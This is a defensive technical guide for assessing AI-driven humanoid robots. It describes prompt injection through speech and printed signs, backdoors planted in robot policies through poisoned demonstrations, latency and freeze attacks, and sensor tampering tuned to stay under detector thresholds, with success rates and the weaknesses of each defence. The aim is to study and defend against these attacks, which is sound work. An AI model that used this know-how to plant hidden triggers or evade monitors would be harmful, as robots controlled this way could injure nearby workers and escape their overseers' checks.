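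In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu reports that one spoken or typed sentence to a Unitree robot's onboard language model led to root access. Combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this could give an attacker complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

The G1 uses a ChatGPT model to turn spoken requests into actions, and heise reports that the researchers induced it to run system commands with root access. The robot had no effective check on the model's output before the operating system carried it out. The fix is to give the model no way to run system commands, and to run its software under an account with few rights. If the robot only filtered spoken requests, any request that got past the filter could still trigger system commands.

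In a demonstration for a reporter, Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. Qiao writes that the robot stopped responding to its own remote and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. An emergency stop on that remote might have failed too, so the workers' stop button at the bench should not depend on the remote.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Warehouse noise can make a robot mishear spoken orders. If a humanoid robot takes 200 spoken orders in a shift and its software mishears 1% of them, it gets two orders wrong. Many of these errors will be harmless, but missing the word "don't" reverses an order. The robot can repeat each order and wait for a yes, which takes a few seconds and catches the errors that the speaker notices.

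Two people can also give a robot conflicting orders, as when one worker calls a humanoid to the bench while another sends it to the rack. If it follows the most recent order, it may turn back towards someone who thinks it is leaving. A simple rule is that one person has command at a time and hands it over explicitly, but anyone may stop the robot without logging in, because a visitor may be the first to notice danger. This also allows a prankster to halt the work.

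Operators may not know which mode a robot is in. A technician who believes the robot is under manual control may step close to it while the scheduling software still controls it, and the robot moves when the next task arrives. A physical selector switch that accepts commands from only one source at a time removes much of this confusion. The mode indicator light should get its signal directly from the switch, because a light controlled by the robot's main computer will show whatever that computer reports, even if it is wrong.

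A robot can lose its source of commands. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a humanoid reportedly lost its remote connection, fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that engineers tried to restrain it and seemed to struggle to power it down. A robot needs a defined response to a lost connection, and staff need a way to cut its power once it is on the floor and can no longer fall on anyone.

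**Workers can also come to trust a robot more than its reliability justifies**, and good performance makes this more likely. Suppose the humanoid moves dangerously once in 20,000 passes. At 480 passes per shift, a worker sees 9,600 in a month of 20 shifts, and the chance that all of them are safe is (1 − 1/20,000)^9,600, or about 62%. After such a month, the worker could reasonably stop watching. Yet over a year of 240 shifts, the same robot would make nearly six dangerous movements on average. Warnings to stay alert are unlikely to work for long, so the assessor should assume that workers are not watching the robot.

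### Defences, from strongest to weakest

The most effective defence is **a short list of permitted actions**, enforced by a separate program between the language model and the robot's controllers. The example humanoid might need only 27 orders: fetch the next bin, place it in one of 24 rack slots, wait, or go to the charger. The assessor can test every order on the list, which would be impossible for every sentence a person might say. Showing a harm rate below 1% takes 299 clean runs per order, so the whole list takes about 8,100 runs, or 135 hours at one run a minute.

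A list like this would have blocked the system commands at GEEKCON. It would also have blocked the dog's fighting pose if the pose had been left off the list. It does not stop a robot from choosing the wrong permitted action. For example, Samarakoon and colleagues used their notes mostly to try to send fruit to the wrong basket, which is an ordinary sorting action. The list is also weaker on a robot whose VLA turns images directly into movements. It limits the order that the VLA receives, but a sign the VLA sees afterwards can still change the robot's movements.

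**Limits tied to place and person** further restrict which commands the robot obeys. The humanoid could refuse to lift a bin above waist height near the bench, and accept mode changes only from a technician with a badge. A program can also compare the model's plan with the order. If the order names rack slot 7, the program rejects a plan for slot 9, even if a sign seen by the camera directs the robot there. This check works only when the order gives a definite destination, which "tidy up over there" does not.

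These limits fail if someone borrows the badge, if the authorised person makes a mistake, or if the robot is wrong about its position. The UC Santa Cruz researchers plan to explore ways to authenticate text that robots read. A cryptographic signature on a sign would prove who issued it, but anyone could photograph the sign and hang a copy elsewhere. The signed message would therefore also have to state where it applies and when it expires.

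For the few hazardous actions that remain, such as restarting after a stop or lifting a bin over the bench, the robot can wait for **physical confirmation**. A worker presses a wired button from a place where they can see the area. A flyer or recorded voice cannot press the button. But if the robot asked for confirmation on every pass, workers would press it 480 times a shift and soon do it without looking. The worker also confirms only the action that the robot announces, and the robot may make a different movement.

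**Model-based screening** comes last, because it relies on a model's judgement to correct a model's judgement. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three methods:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning the model to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| A second query that checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text in the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

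When the operator stated the full sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of the notes every time despite the warning. An attacker who knew this would use one of those two, and the 6.7% figure would be irrelevant. A second query also takes time, and Li and colleagues warn that a delayed safety check can make a correct decision useless. Checking a plan once per bin is practical, but checking every new chunk of movement probably isn't.

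Masking text worked every time in the study, but the humanoid has to read bin labels. The maker could mask the text from the language model and read the labels with a separate barcode scanner, whose software accepts only known bin numbers. The assessor should still test the masking with handwriting, other languages and curved surfaces, because the study used printed notes on a flat table.

### Whether a well-behaved model is enough

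Better language models may reduce the need for other defences against misleading signs. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. A simple warning almost eliminated the attacks on Gemini. A model receives a sign as part of an image and an order as text, so it has some information to tell them apart, and training can improve how well it uses that information.

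A spoken command may reach the model without any indication of who gave it. Suppose the software transcribes what it hears and passes on only the words. If a worker and an intruder both tell the robot to bring a bin to the bench, the model receives the same input, and no amount of training would let it tell them apart. The robot needs another way to identify the speaker, such as a badge or a paired handset.

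Good behaviour in conversation doesn't guarantee safe movement. A model that refuses to hit someone may still agree to put down a bin where a worker's hand is, because nothing in the request sounds harmful. A model can pass every test of these behaviours and still respond to a trigger word planted in its training. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a robot with such a trigger attacked an artificial hand with a knife. An attacker who controls the robot through its radio link or motor channel bypasses the language model.

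The assessor can test the speech channel in a few minutes. A worker gives the humanoid an order, and then a visitor without a badge repeats it word for word. If the robot obeys both, its language model is accepting commands without information about who gave them.

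## Checking training data and model files

An order from an authorised worker can still lead to a dangerous movement if someone planted a backdoor in the robot's policy during training. For example, the robot may drop its bin when a certain object is in view, even though neither the network nor the camera has been compromised. Unlike an adversarial patch, which exploits weaknesses a model already has, a backdoor of this kind requires access to the model's training, so the assessor has to find out who had that access.

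### From base model to robot

Few companies train a robot policy from scratch. Suppose the humanoid's supplier downloads an open base model that others trained on recordings from many robots. The supplier adds demonstrations that volunteers shared online and a few hundred recorded in the warehouse. A contractor then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on this new data. The contractor delivers either a whole new model or an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that works alongside the unchanged base model. The supplier then sends the files to the robots as an update.

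| Stage | Who could alter it | What the buyer can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Its publisher, or someone who replaces the file on a download site | That the file is the one the publisher released, but not what went into its training |
| Shared demonstrations | Any contributor | Who contributed, and what each recording shows |
| Fine-tuning | The contractor, or anyone with access to its computers | Who ran it and on which data; another company can repeat it |
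| Adapter file | Whoever trained it or passed it on | Its signature, and who trained it |
| Update to the robot | Someone who controls the update server or a technician's laptop | The maker's signature and the installed version |

Shared demonstrations are the easiest target for attackers to reach. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) count 481 datasets and 22,900 recorded episodes in the community collection of LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform. They warn that nothing guarantees that contributors to such collections are trustworthy.

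### How a backdoor coexists with normal performance

A backdoored model learns two things at once. In simplified form, its training solves

minimise over θ: E[ d( π(x), a ) ] + λ · E[ d( π(x ⊕ t), b ) ]

The symbols π, x, a and d mean the same as in the formula for adversarial patches. The policy's parameters are θ, the trigger is t, the action the attacker wants is b, and λ sets the weight of the attack. The first term covers scenes without the trigger and the second covers scenes with it. Because the inputs differ, a large model can do well on both. An attacker who can only add recordings to the training data gets much the same effect, because ordinary training then fits the good and bad examples together.

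*BadVLA* (2025) describes a different attack, which a dishonest training provider could carry out. The provider first trains the part of the model that processes images, so that pictures with the trigger produce very different numerical features from the same pictures without it. (The similarity between the two sets of features fell from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction.) The provider then freezes this part and trains the rest on ordinary data only. Because the rest of the model is never trained on the unusual features, the arm moves erratically when the trigger appears.

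An acceptance test on ordinary tasks measures

harm rate = (1 − q) · h₀ + q · h₁

where q is the share of test runs that contain the trigger, h₀ is the harm rate without it and h₁ the harm rate with it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost always have q = 0. Three million clean runs would then establish that h₀ is low and reveal nothing about h₁.

The backdoor is rarely visible in normal performance either. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and backdoored versions of five models on five real tasks, and the backdoor lowered ordinary success by at most 3.7 percentage points. Cruder attacks are easier to notice. *BadVLA* tested two simpler poisoning methods for comparison, and the models failed every task, with or without the trigger.

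One careful attack did reduce the robot's ordinary performance. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the *BadVLA* backdoor into the policy of a real robot arm. Without the trigger, the arm succeeded in 17 of 30 runs on a strawberry task, compared with 26 of 30 for the clean policy, and in 28 of 30 runs on a block task, compared with 30 of 30. A buyer without the clean policy to compare against would see only that the arm was mediocre at the strawberry task.

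### Attacks that make the task fail

In the simulated LIBERO tasks, *BadVLA* used a coloured block in the image, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. The OpenVLA arm completed 93% to 100% of its tasks without the trigger and 0% to 5% with it. When the trigger was present, the arm started normally and then drifted off course, so a warehouse worker would probably take the failure for an ordinary mistake. The attacker does not choose where the arm goes.

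Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting position as the trigger. They altered 10% of the fine-tuning recordings so that the policy failed whenever a small SO-101 arm started from a slightly unusual posture. The attack success rate, which counts any task failure, was between 89.5% and 98.3% on tasks that included placing a block in a bin, opening a drawer and pressing a button. The team describes 100 trials per task, but 100 yes-or-no trials cannot produce a figure such as 98.3%, so the number of trials behind each result is unclear.

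This attacker needs to alter the training data and later set the robot's posture. Guo and colleagues assume a maintenance technician who calibrates the joints, and the example humanoid gets such a calibration visit twice a year. A walking robot seldom starts a task in exactly the same posture, so the trigger would be harder to use on it than on a bolted-down arm.

Bühler and Schutera tested how little poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained SmolVLA to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 clean recordings and zero, one or three poisoned ones. With three poisoned recordings, an SO-101 arm locked into a fixed posture and completed none of the 90 runs in which the instruction contained the trigger word. With one poisoned recording, it completed 6.7%. The trigger word itself caused part of the drop, because the success rate of the model trained only on clean recordings also fell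 to 27.8% when the instruction contained it.

Without the trigger word, each model succeeded in about half its runs. With 30 such runs per model, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%, so the study cannot rule out a moderate change in normal performance. It also covers only one task, one model and one trigger word.

Three in 323 is about 1%, and the same share of the LeRobot collection would be roughly 230 recordings. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the attack would work at that scale. They also cite research in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough to attack language models of very different sizes. If robot policies behave the same way, a larger collection would offer little protection.

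### Attacks that select a harmful action

Some backdoors make a robot fail its task, which may harm nobody, although a humanoid that freezes with a worker's hand between the bin and the rack is still dangerous. Others make the robot take a particular action. In *DropVLA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA to open its gripper when a red mark appeared in the camera image. In simulation, they showed the mark just after the arm had lifted an object, and counted a success only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The attack worked in 98.7% to 99.8% of trials, with between 0.31% (one or two) and 5% of the 432 training recordings poisoned.

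On a real Franka arm, with 4% of the recordings poisoned and a small blue cube as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the camera's movement, which shifts the cube's position in the image. In their simulations, moving the red mark from the corner of the image to the centre cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%, which supports this explanation. A humanoid's swaying camera might weaken such a trigger, as it might weaken a patch, but the trigger's position made hardly any difference in *BadVLA*.

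If the example humanoid opened its hands at the wrong moment, it would drop a 10 kg bin. A bin dropped from 1.5 metres would hit a worker's foot with about 147 joules of energy.

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a task planner, a language model that writes a list of steps for other software to carry out. The attack leaves the model unchanged and poisons only a soft prompt, a small adapter of learned numbers that the software puts in front of each request. A buyer who verified only the model file would therefore not detect the attack.

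When a request contained a trigger word, planners built on seven language models produced 97.3% to 100% of the harmful steps that the attacker had chosen. This score gives partial credit, so a plan that finds and picks up a knife but does nothing with it still earns some credit. Without a trigger word, 99.4% to 100% of the plans were free of the harmful steps. One planner also learned two triggers, each with its own harmful plan, and both worked 99.1% of the time.

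IROS 2026, a robotics conference, accepted the MuTRAP paper. The paper's evidence from a real robot is a demonstration, and *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* contains one video of a harmful plan and one of a normal plan. Koetsier's article about a robot attacking an artificial hand appears to describe this experiment. Its title mentions a humanoid, but the robot was a UR5e arm on a wheeled base, used in a laboratory with a toy knife and a toy hand. The experiment shows that a robot can carry out a harmful plan, but not how often it would succeed.

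Attackers are gaining more control over the results of their attacks. In *TrapVLA* (2026), text placed before the instruction causes a failure that the attacker has configured. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues poison 1% of the data to make a policy follow an entire path chosen by the attacker, and report success on four VLAs in simulation.

| Study | Attacker's access | Effect of the trigger | In simulation | On a real robot |
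|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Controls the training | Task fails | Arm completes 0–5% of tasks | Arm completed 2 of 60 runs (tested by Fu and colleagues) |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% of fine-tuning data, and the starting posture | Task fails | Works in 43–90% of trials | Works in 90–98% |
| Bühler and Schutera | 3 of 323 recordings | Arm holds a fixed posture | Not tested | Arm completed 0 of 90 runs |
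| Xu and colleagues | 0.31–5% of fine-tuning data | Gripper opens | Works in 99–100% | Works in 20% of 200 trials |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Training of the adapter, or its data | Harmful plan | 97–100% of harmful steps | One demonstration |

In all of these studies, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, and none documents a backdoor in a robot in commercial use. This is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor has no visible effect until someone triggers it, and most of these would then make the robot look clumsy.

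### Provenance records, signatures and the recordings themselves

A provenance record lists where each model file and dataset came from, who changed it and who ran the training. It lets a buyer exclude anonymous data and trace which robots are affected when someone later finds a poisoned dataset. It cannot reveal a dishonest contributor. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping such a record but did not test whether it stops an attack.

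Signatures on model files work like signatures on firmware, and protect the file from signing until it reaches the robot. They would stop an intruder from swapping the adapter on the update server. If the contractor poisoned the adapter before the supplier signed it, the robot will verify the signature and load the backdoor. The buyer can reduce this risk by having another company repeat the fine-tuning from the same data. The two models' weights will not match exactly, because training involves chance. If the data itself is poisoned, both models would have the same backdoor.

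Inspecting the data by watching it is fairly practical. The recordings in Bühler and Schutera's experiment last 15 seconds each, so a person could watch all 323 in about 80 minutes. The LeRobot collection has 10.6 million frames, which would take about 98 hours to watch at 30 frames a second.

Software could make a more specific check by comparing each recorded command with the movement that follows. Guo et al., Bühler et al. and Xu et al. all made poisoned examples by changing the recorded commands of normal demonstrations, so the commands no longer match what the arm does. In Xu et al.'s data, for instance, the command is to open the gripper, but the gripper stays closed in the video. The check should flag such recordings, though none of the three teams tried it. It would miss an attack in which someone physically demonstrates the harmful action, because the command and the movement would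 match.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester could try to set off the backdoor, but finding the exact trigger by trial and error is impractical. The trigger words in *MuTRAP* are two tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion such pairs. Trying them all at one request a second would take 32 years. Faster methods look for an unusually strong link between one trigger and one output. Al Nahian and colleagues expect that using several triggers would make this link harder to detect, but they did not test any defence.

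The tester may not need the exact trigger, however. Al Nahian and colleagues measured how often an unrelated word set off the harmful plan by accident. This happened in up to 71.6% of cases in a planner with ten triggers taken from earlier research or picked at random, and in 2.5% of cases in one with ten carefully optimised triggers. If attempts were independent, 100 requests with a random extra word would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975^100) of exposing even the optimised backdoor. Real attempts are not fully independent, and the 2.5% figure comes from one small language model, but the test takes very little effort.

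Visual triggers can also work after their appearance changes. The red mark in *DropVLA* still worked when it was changed to a triangle, doubled in size or reduced to a fifth of its opacity. A tester could therefore search for triggers by placing a few dozen coloured objects in many positions and watching for sudden movements. This helps the tester only if the trigger is simple, and none of these studies measured how often such a search succeeds.

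### Repairing a suspect model

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one would show what the training changed, but defenders usually have no trusted model, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They make a substitute by briefly fine-tuning the original pretrained model on a few clean samples, then use it to find and remove the suspicious changes. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead resets suspicious parameters to their pretrained values. Both methods were designed for models that answer questions about images, not VLAs, and both rely on the pretrained model being clean.

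Fine-tuning a model on clean data does not always remove a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack that puts a backdoor into a vision-language-action (VLA) model before its release, in the parameters that later fine-tuning changes least. After clean fine-tuning, the attack still worked in 95.3% of simulated LIBERO trials and 79.8% of trials on real robots.

Studies disagree on how well retraining removes a backdoor. In *BadVLA*, the attack still succeeded 71% to 100% of the time after further training on new groups of tasks. *Inject Once Survive Later* repeated the *BadVLA* attack and found that fine-tuning on clean data reduced its success rate to 31.7% in LIBERO and 36.6% on real tasks. Differences in how the teams retrained the model might explain the gap. Even the lower rates are far too high for a robot working beside people.

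Fu and colleagues tested a repair method that checks how the model's weights changed and resets some of them. After the repair, the *BadVLA* backdoor still had an average attack success rate of 99.9%, and the backdoor from *Inject Once Survive Later* had 60.1%. Pruning, which removes parts of the network, did no better. Guo and colleagues' attack still worked more than 90% of the time after pruning, while the model's ordinary performance declined.

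Retraining works much better once the trigger is known. *TMT* (2026) trains a copy of the backdoored model on the same scenes with and without the trigger, so that it acts in both as the original does without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the success rate on the intended task rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for three backdoors. The team calls the result preliminary, and the method works only if the trigger is known.

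### Detecting the trigger while the robot works

Two recent defences look for signs of a trigger inside the VLA each time it runs. One, by Fu and colleagues, records the model's internal uncertainty on clean runs and flags scenes where the uncertainty departs from its usual pattern. It then searches for a small area of the image whose removal restores the pattern, and paints over it. In simulation, this cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 7.0% for *BadVLA* and to 2.2% for the attack that survives fine-tuning, with no false alarms in 4,000 clean runs. On the real arm with the trigger in view, the defence raised task success from 1 of 30 runs to 15 on the strawberry task and from 1 to 24 on the blocks.

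These results cover only visual triggers in a compact area, and a comparison by another team is less favourable. *TMT* learns what normal runs look like from the model's inputs and from how its features change between layers. The team fitted each detector on three tasks and tested it on seven others. One of the backdoors, GoBA, uses an object in the scene to send the arm after a different goal. STRIP is an older detection method from image classification. The table gives the share of attacked runs each detector caught, with its false-alarm rate on clean runs in brackets.

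| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 100% (0.6%) | 83% (8.6%) | 74% (0%) |
| *TrustVLA* | 100% (0.6%) | 18% (51%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| STRIP | 23% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 0.8% (2%) |

The *TMT* team had more reason to tune its own detector than to tune the others, and describes the comparison as post hoc. The part of its method that catches most attacks on unfamiliar tasks chooses what to monitor only after the detector has confirmed one attack on a familiar task, and in a warehouse that attack could injure someone.

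A humanoid with a short list of tasks is an easier case, because the supplier can record normal runs of all of them. With that data, *TMT* detected the three attacks at rates of 100%, 95% and 100%, with false alarms in 0.6% to 1.6% of clean runs. If each of the 480 passes in a shift counts as a run, that is about three to eight false alarms per shift.

Slow detection remains a problem. Even with data from every task, the alarm for *DropVLA* came on average 2.4 model runs after the trigger appeared. On a humanoid that plans 2.5 times a second, that delay would be about one second, but a bin dropped from 1.5 metres lands in 0.55 seconds. Monitors that look only at the robot's movements would tend to react even later.

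### Making a trigger useless

The assessor can also block some triggers without knowing what they are. The list of 27 permitted orders keeps trigger words from reaching the policy, as long as the policy receives only the fixed text of each order. A program that moves the arms to a reference posture before each task would remove a trigger hidden in their starting position, as long as the technician who could set the trigger cannot also change the reference posture.

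Visual triggers have no such bottleneck, because the policy needs the camera image. Xu and colleagues propose defending against them by checking a dangerous action just before the robot carries it out. On the humanoid, a program outside the policy could let the hands open only when force sensors in the wrists show that the rack is carrying the bin. This check would work even if the trigger is unknown, and it would also catch ordinary mistakes. Xu and colleagues have not tested it. It would need an exception for freeing a trapped hand, and it would not stop a backdoor that makes the robot swing the bin into a worker instead of dropping it.

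## Protecting the real-time control loop

A humanoid robot with a sound policy can still hurt someone if the control loop that keeps it upright fails. The loop needs current, accurate sensor data, and its commands have to reach the motors on time and unaltered. An accident or an attacker on the robot's network can break any of these conditions.

| What the loop needs | Failure by accident | Failure by attack |
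|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | An overloaded computer handles readings late | Someone floods the network, or sends recorded readings as new ones |
| True data | A gyroscope drifts | Someone adds a false value to the tilt reading |
| Commands on time | Radio interference drops messages | Someone jams a link or takes up processor time |
| Correct commands and gains | A technician loads the wrong settings | Someone rewrites a command, or changes how stiffly the joints respond |

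### How much delay a balancing robot can tolerate

Engineers often model a standing humanoid as an inverted pendulum, a mass on top of a stiff leg that pivots at the foot. Suppose the humanoid's centre of mass is h = 0.9 m above the floor. When it is a small distance x in front of the pivot, gravity accelerates it further forward at (g/h) · x, where g is 9.81 m/s². Its position and its speed v combine into one number,

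d = x + v / √(g/h)

Without correction, d grows as e^(t√(g/h)). Here √(g/h) is about 3.3 per second, so a disturbance reaches about 1.4 times its original size after 100 milliseconds and 1.9 times after 200.

Suppose a worker bumps the robot so that d reaches 7 cm, and the toes are 12 cm in front of the pivot. The ankles can bring the robot back only while d is less than 12 cm. If the correction starts after 100 milliseconds, d is 9.7 cm and the robot can recover. If it starts after 200 milliseconds, d is 13.5 cm and the robot has to take a step, perhaps towards the workers. The correction must therefore start within ln(12/7) / 3.3, or about 0.16 seconds.

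A real robot may tolerate less delay than the pendulum figure, because a controller that acts on old readings can push the wrong way. The experiment in which tiny timing delays made a small humanoid fall suggests the pendulum figure is too high. The assessor should find the real limit by adding delay in small steps while the robot hangs in a harness.

The delay that matters is the total from sensor to motor. Five programs that run in sequence, each within a 20-millisecond limit, can take 100 milliseconds in total. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker can stay within each program's limit and still overload the whole system.

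Lost messages have a similar effect, because motors often keep following the last command they received. If a link loses 1% of its messages at random, the chance of losing any given five in a row is one in 10 billion. At 50 messages a second, that happens about once in 55,000 hours. An attacker who jams the link can block any number in a row, so the longest gap matters more than the average loss rate.

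In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) restate a theorem that a stable control loop remains stable at any rate of random data loss below 100%, provided that the system does not become unstable when the data stop. Water tanks can meet this condition, but a standing humanoid robot cannot. Operators may also mistake deliberate blocking for a bad network.

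### What late plans do to the hands

The VLA is outside the balance loop, so a late plan makes the hands act on an outdated image but does not topple the robot. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulation by giving a robot arm moving targets and delaying its VLA by 0 to 250 milliseconds, with 200 runs per condition. For targets moving at 10 cm a second, a 100-millisecond delay cut the open model π0.5's success rate at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up a bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the results by only a few percentage points.

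Part of the loss comes from old images. The plate moves 2 cm in 200 milliseconds, and the bowl has to land within a 3 cm zone around the plate's centre. The rest comes from the arm standing still while the model computes. On a task with a moving basket, 200 milliseconds of delay made the arm approach its target 34% more slowly on average. Letting the arm continue its old plan during the computation raised success on that task from 48.5% to 81.5%. The same change improved another model, GR00T N1.7, only from 30% to 32%, so a supplier cannot assume that a fix for one VLA will work for another.

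The model's success rate also depends on where it runs. With the plate moving at 7.5 cm a second, π0.5 at its best settings succeeded 95.0% of the time with a delay typical of a nearby server (38 milliseconds), 84.5% with one typical of an onboard computer (73 milliseconds) and 41.5% with one typical of a slow cloud connection (218 milliseconds). A supplier that moves the humanoid's VLA to the cloud after the acceptance test should therefore repeat the test.

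Designers have several ways to tolerate delay. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes systems that pair a slow model with a fast local policy, or correct an old plan using the current image. *ActECC* (2026) estimates from the robot's motion how long a plan will stay usable and requests the next one in time. These methods address ordinary network delays, but an attacker can cause a longer delay than the designers expected, so the humanoid also needs an expiry time for each plan, after which it keeps its balance, holds the bin and waits.

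### Attacks that slow or freeze a model

An attacker can slow a model down without interfering with the network. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, attacked vision-language planners, which write out their reasoning before choosing an action. Using only queries to a model, they searched for sign text that makes such a planner reason at great length. Added to road photographs, the signs made three planners up to 6.96 times slower. Random text had almost no effect.

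They then printed a sign on A3 paper and put it about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle. The three planners took 4.74, 2.06 and 2.03 times as long as without the sign. The test used one indoor scene, with three repeats per measurement. The vehicle did not have to drive anywhere, so the test shows that a printed sign can slow a planner, but not that the delay causes an accident.

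VLAs may be less exposed to slowdown attacks because they output movements rather than long passages of reasoning. A VLA that always computes an action chunk of the same length in the same number of steps does nearly the same work for every image. Li and colleagues explain that other VLAs generate their actions token by token, which takes longer as the number of action values grows. If such a model also decides when to stop, an attacker could try to prolong its output. The assessor should ask the supplier which design the humanoid uses.

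The defence is a hard limit on the model's computation. Gu and colleagues point out that telling the model to answer briefly does not set a limit, because the model may ignore the instruction. Limits can also cut off a difficult but legitimate task. For the humanoid, the limit should be a deadline in seconds, because the same number of tokens can take longer on one computer than on another. If the planner misses the deadline, the software should discard the unfinished plan and let the robot wait. An attacker could still use a sign to halt the robot's work.

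Freezing a VLA is a different attack, because the model may respond on time but command no movement. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) changed each colour value in a camera image by at most 4 levels on a 0–255 scale. They chose the changes to make the model output its signal for ending or withholding movement, whatever the instruction. This worked on 95.4% of images for OpenVLA, 73.3% for SpatialVLA and 59.8% for π0. Random noise froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two models.

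The attacker in this study needs full access to the model and has to alter the image data directly. The team tested the attack only on simulated benchmarks. They argue that the altered image stays effective because a frozen robot's camera stays still. A standing humanoid sways a little, so the attack might not keep it frozen as well.

An attacker with a loudspeaker may be able to stop a robot that responds to speech. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), Gu and colleagues report that short false hazard warnings made language models halt the robots they controlled, with a hard stop in up to 98.3% of cases. Two different warnings worked two to four times as well as the same warning repeated. Filtering out such phrases would stop the attack, but the robot would then also ignore a worker who shouts a real warning. In a warehouse, it is better to accept the false stops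 and have someone check the scene before the robot restarts.

A frozen humanoid looks much like one that is waiting for work. Its balance loop keeps running normally, so checks on its sensors and motors find nothing wrong. A simple timer outside the VLA can help by turning on a light and messaging the supervisor when the humanoid has an unfinished task and its hands have not moved for five seconds.

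### Finding false readings with a residual

A residual is the difference between a sensor's reading and the reading a model of the robot predicted. For example, when the humanoid's feet are flat on the floor, it can calculate its tilt from the angles of its leg joints and compare the result with the reading from the tilt sensor in its torso.

Single readings are noisy, so a cumulative-sum detector adds up the evidence:

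S = max(0, S + |r| − b)

Here r is the latest residual and b is an allowance for normal error. The detector raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that if b is too small, S climbs until it causes a false alarm.

With b = 0.5°, a threshold of 2°, 50 readings a second and no noise, a false tilt of 5° adds 4.5° to S and raises the alarm at once. An error of 0.9° adds 0.4° each time and raises the alarm on the sixth reading, after 0.12 seconds. A constant error of 0.4° is below b, so S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. The robot then misjudges the position of its centre of mass by 0.9 m × sin(0.4°), or about 6 mm, which is small compared with a foot that reaches 12 cm forward.

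The same arithmetic gives a general limit. S is never smaller than the sum of all |r| − b since the start, so if the detector stays silent for n readings,

total of |r| ≤ threshold + n · b

In this example, the average error over one second can be at most 0.54°. An attacker who knows both settings can reach that limit without triggering the detector, as *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes. The detector therefore limits the harm a careful attacker can do but does not eliminate it.

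Lowering b or the threshold leaves the attacker less room to tamper undetected but causes more false alarms. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) shows how to choose settings that give a desired false-alarm rate. The humanoid takes 1.44 million readings in an eight-hour shift, so a rate of one in 100,000 would still produce about 14 false alarms.

Limiting the residual also does not always limit the harm. Many robots estimate tilt by summing the gyroscope's rotation measurements and then moving the estimate slightly towards the tilt calculated from accelerometer data. If each reading closes 2% of the gap, an attacker who controls the accelerometer data can keep the residual at exactly 0.5°, so that S never rises but the estimate moves by 0.01° at each reading. After ten seconds the estimate is wrong by 5°, and the centre of mass is 78 mm from its estimated position.

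Murguia and Ruths calculated the most harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, using a simulated chemical reactor as their example. Their limit holds only for systems that are stable without control, which includes the reactor but not a balancing robot. On the humanoid, the prediction therefore has to come from sensors that the attacker does not control. The comparison with the leg joints would reveal the 5° error, and pressure sensors in the feet would provide a third measurement.

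### Attacks designed to stay hidden

Teixeira and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system, which data they can read, and which data they can change. Attackers with more knowledge and access can carry out attacks that are harder to detect.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When an ordinary residual detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: a constant false value | Some data to alter and limited knowledge of the system | The false value grows slowly and stays small enough |
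| Replay: old readings sent as new | Access to record and overwrite the readings | The old readings still fit the detector's predictions |
| Zero-dynamics: commands with no visible effect on the sensors | Control of the motor commands and an exact model | The system starts in a suitable state |
| Covert: false commands plus corrected readings | Full access to commands and readings, and an exact model | The attacker subtracts the effect of the commands from the readings |

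A humanoid standing on both feet shows how a zero-dynamics attack can stay hidden. Its legs can push against each other through the floor without changing any joint angle, until a foot slips. Force sensors in the legs would detect the strain. Teixeira and colleagues prove that the hidden effect dies away in some systems and grows in others, depending on their physics. Only an effect that grows can take the system to a dangerous state.

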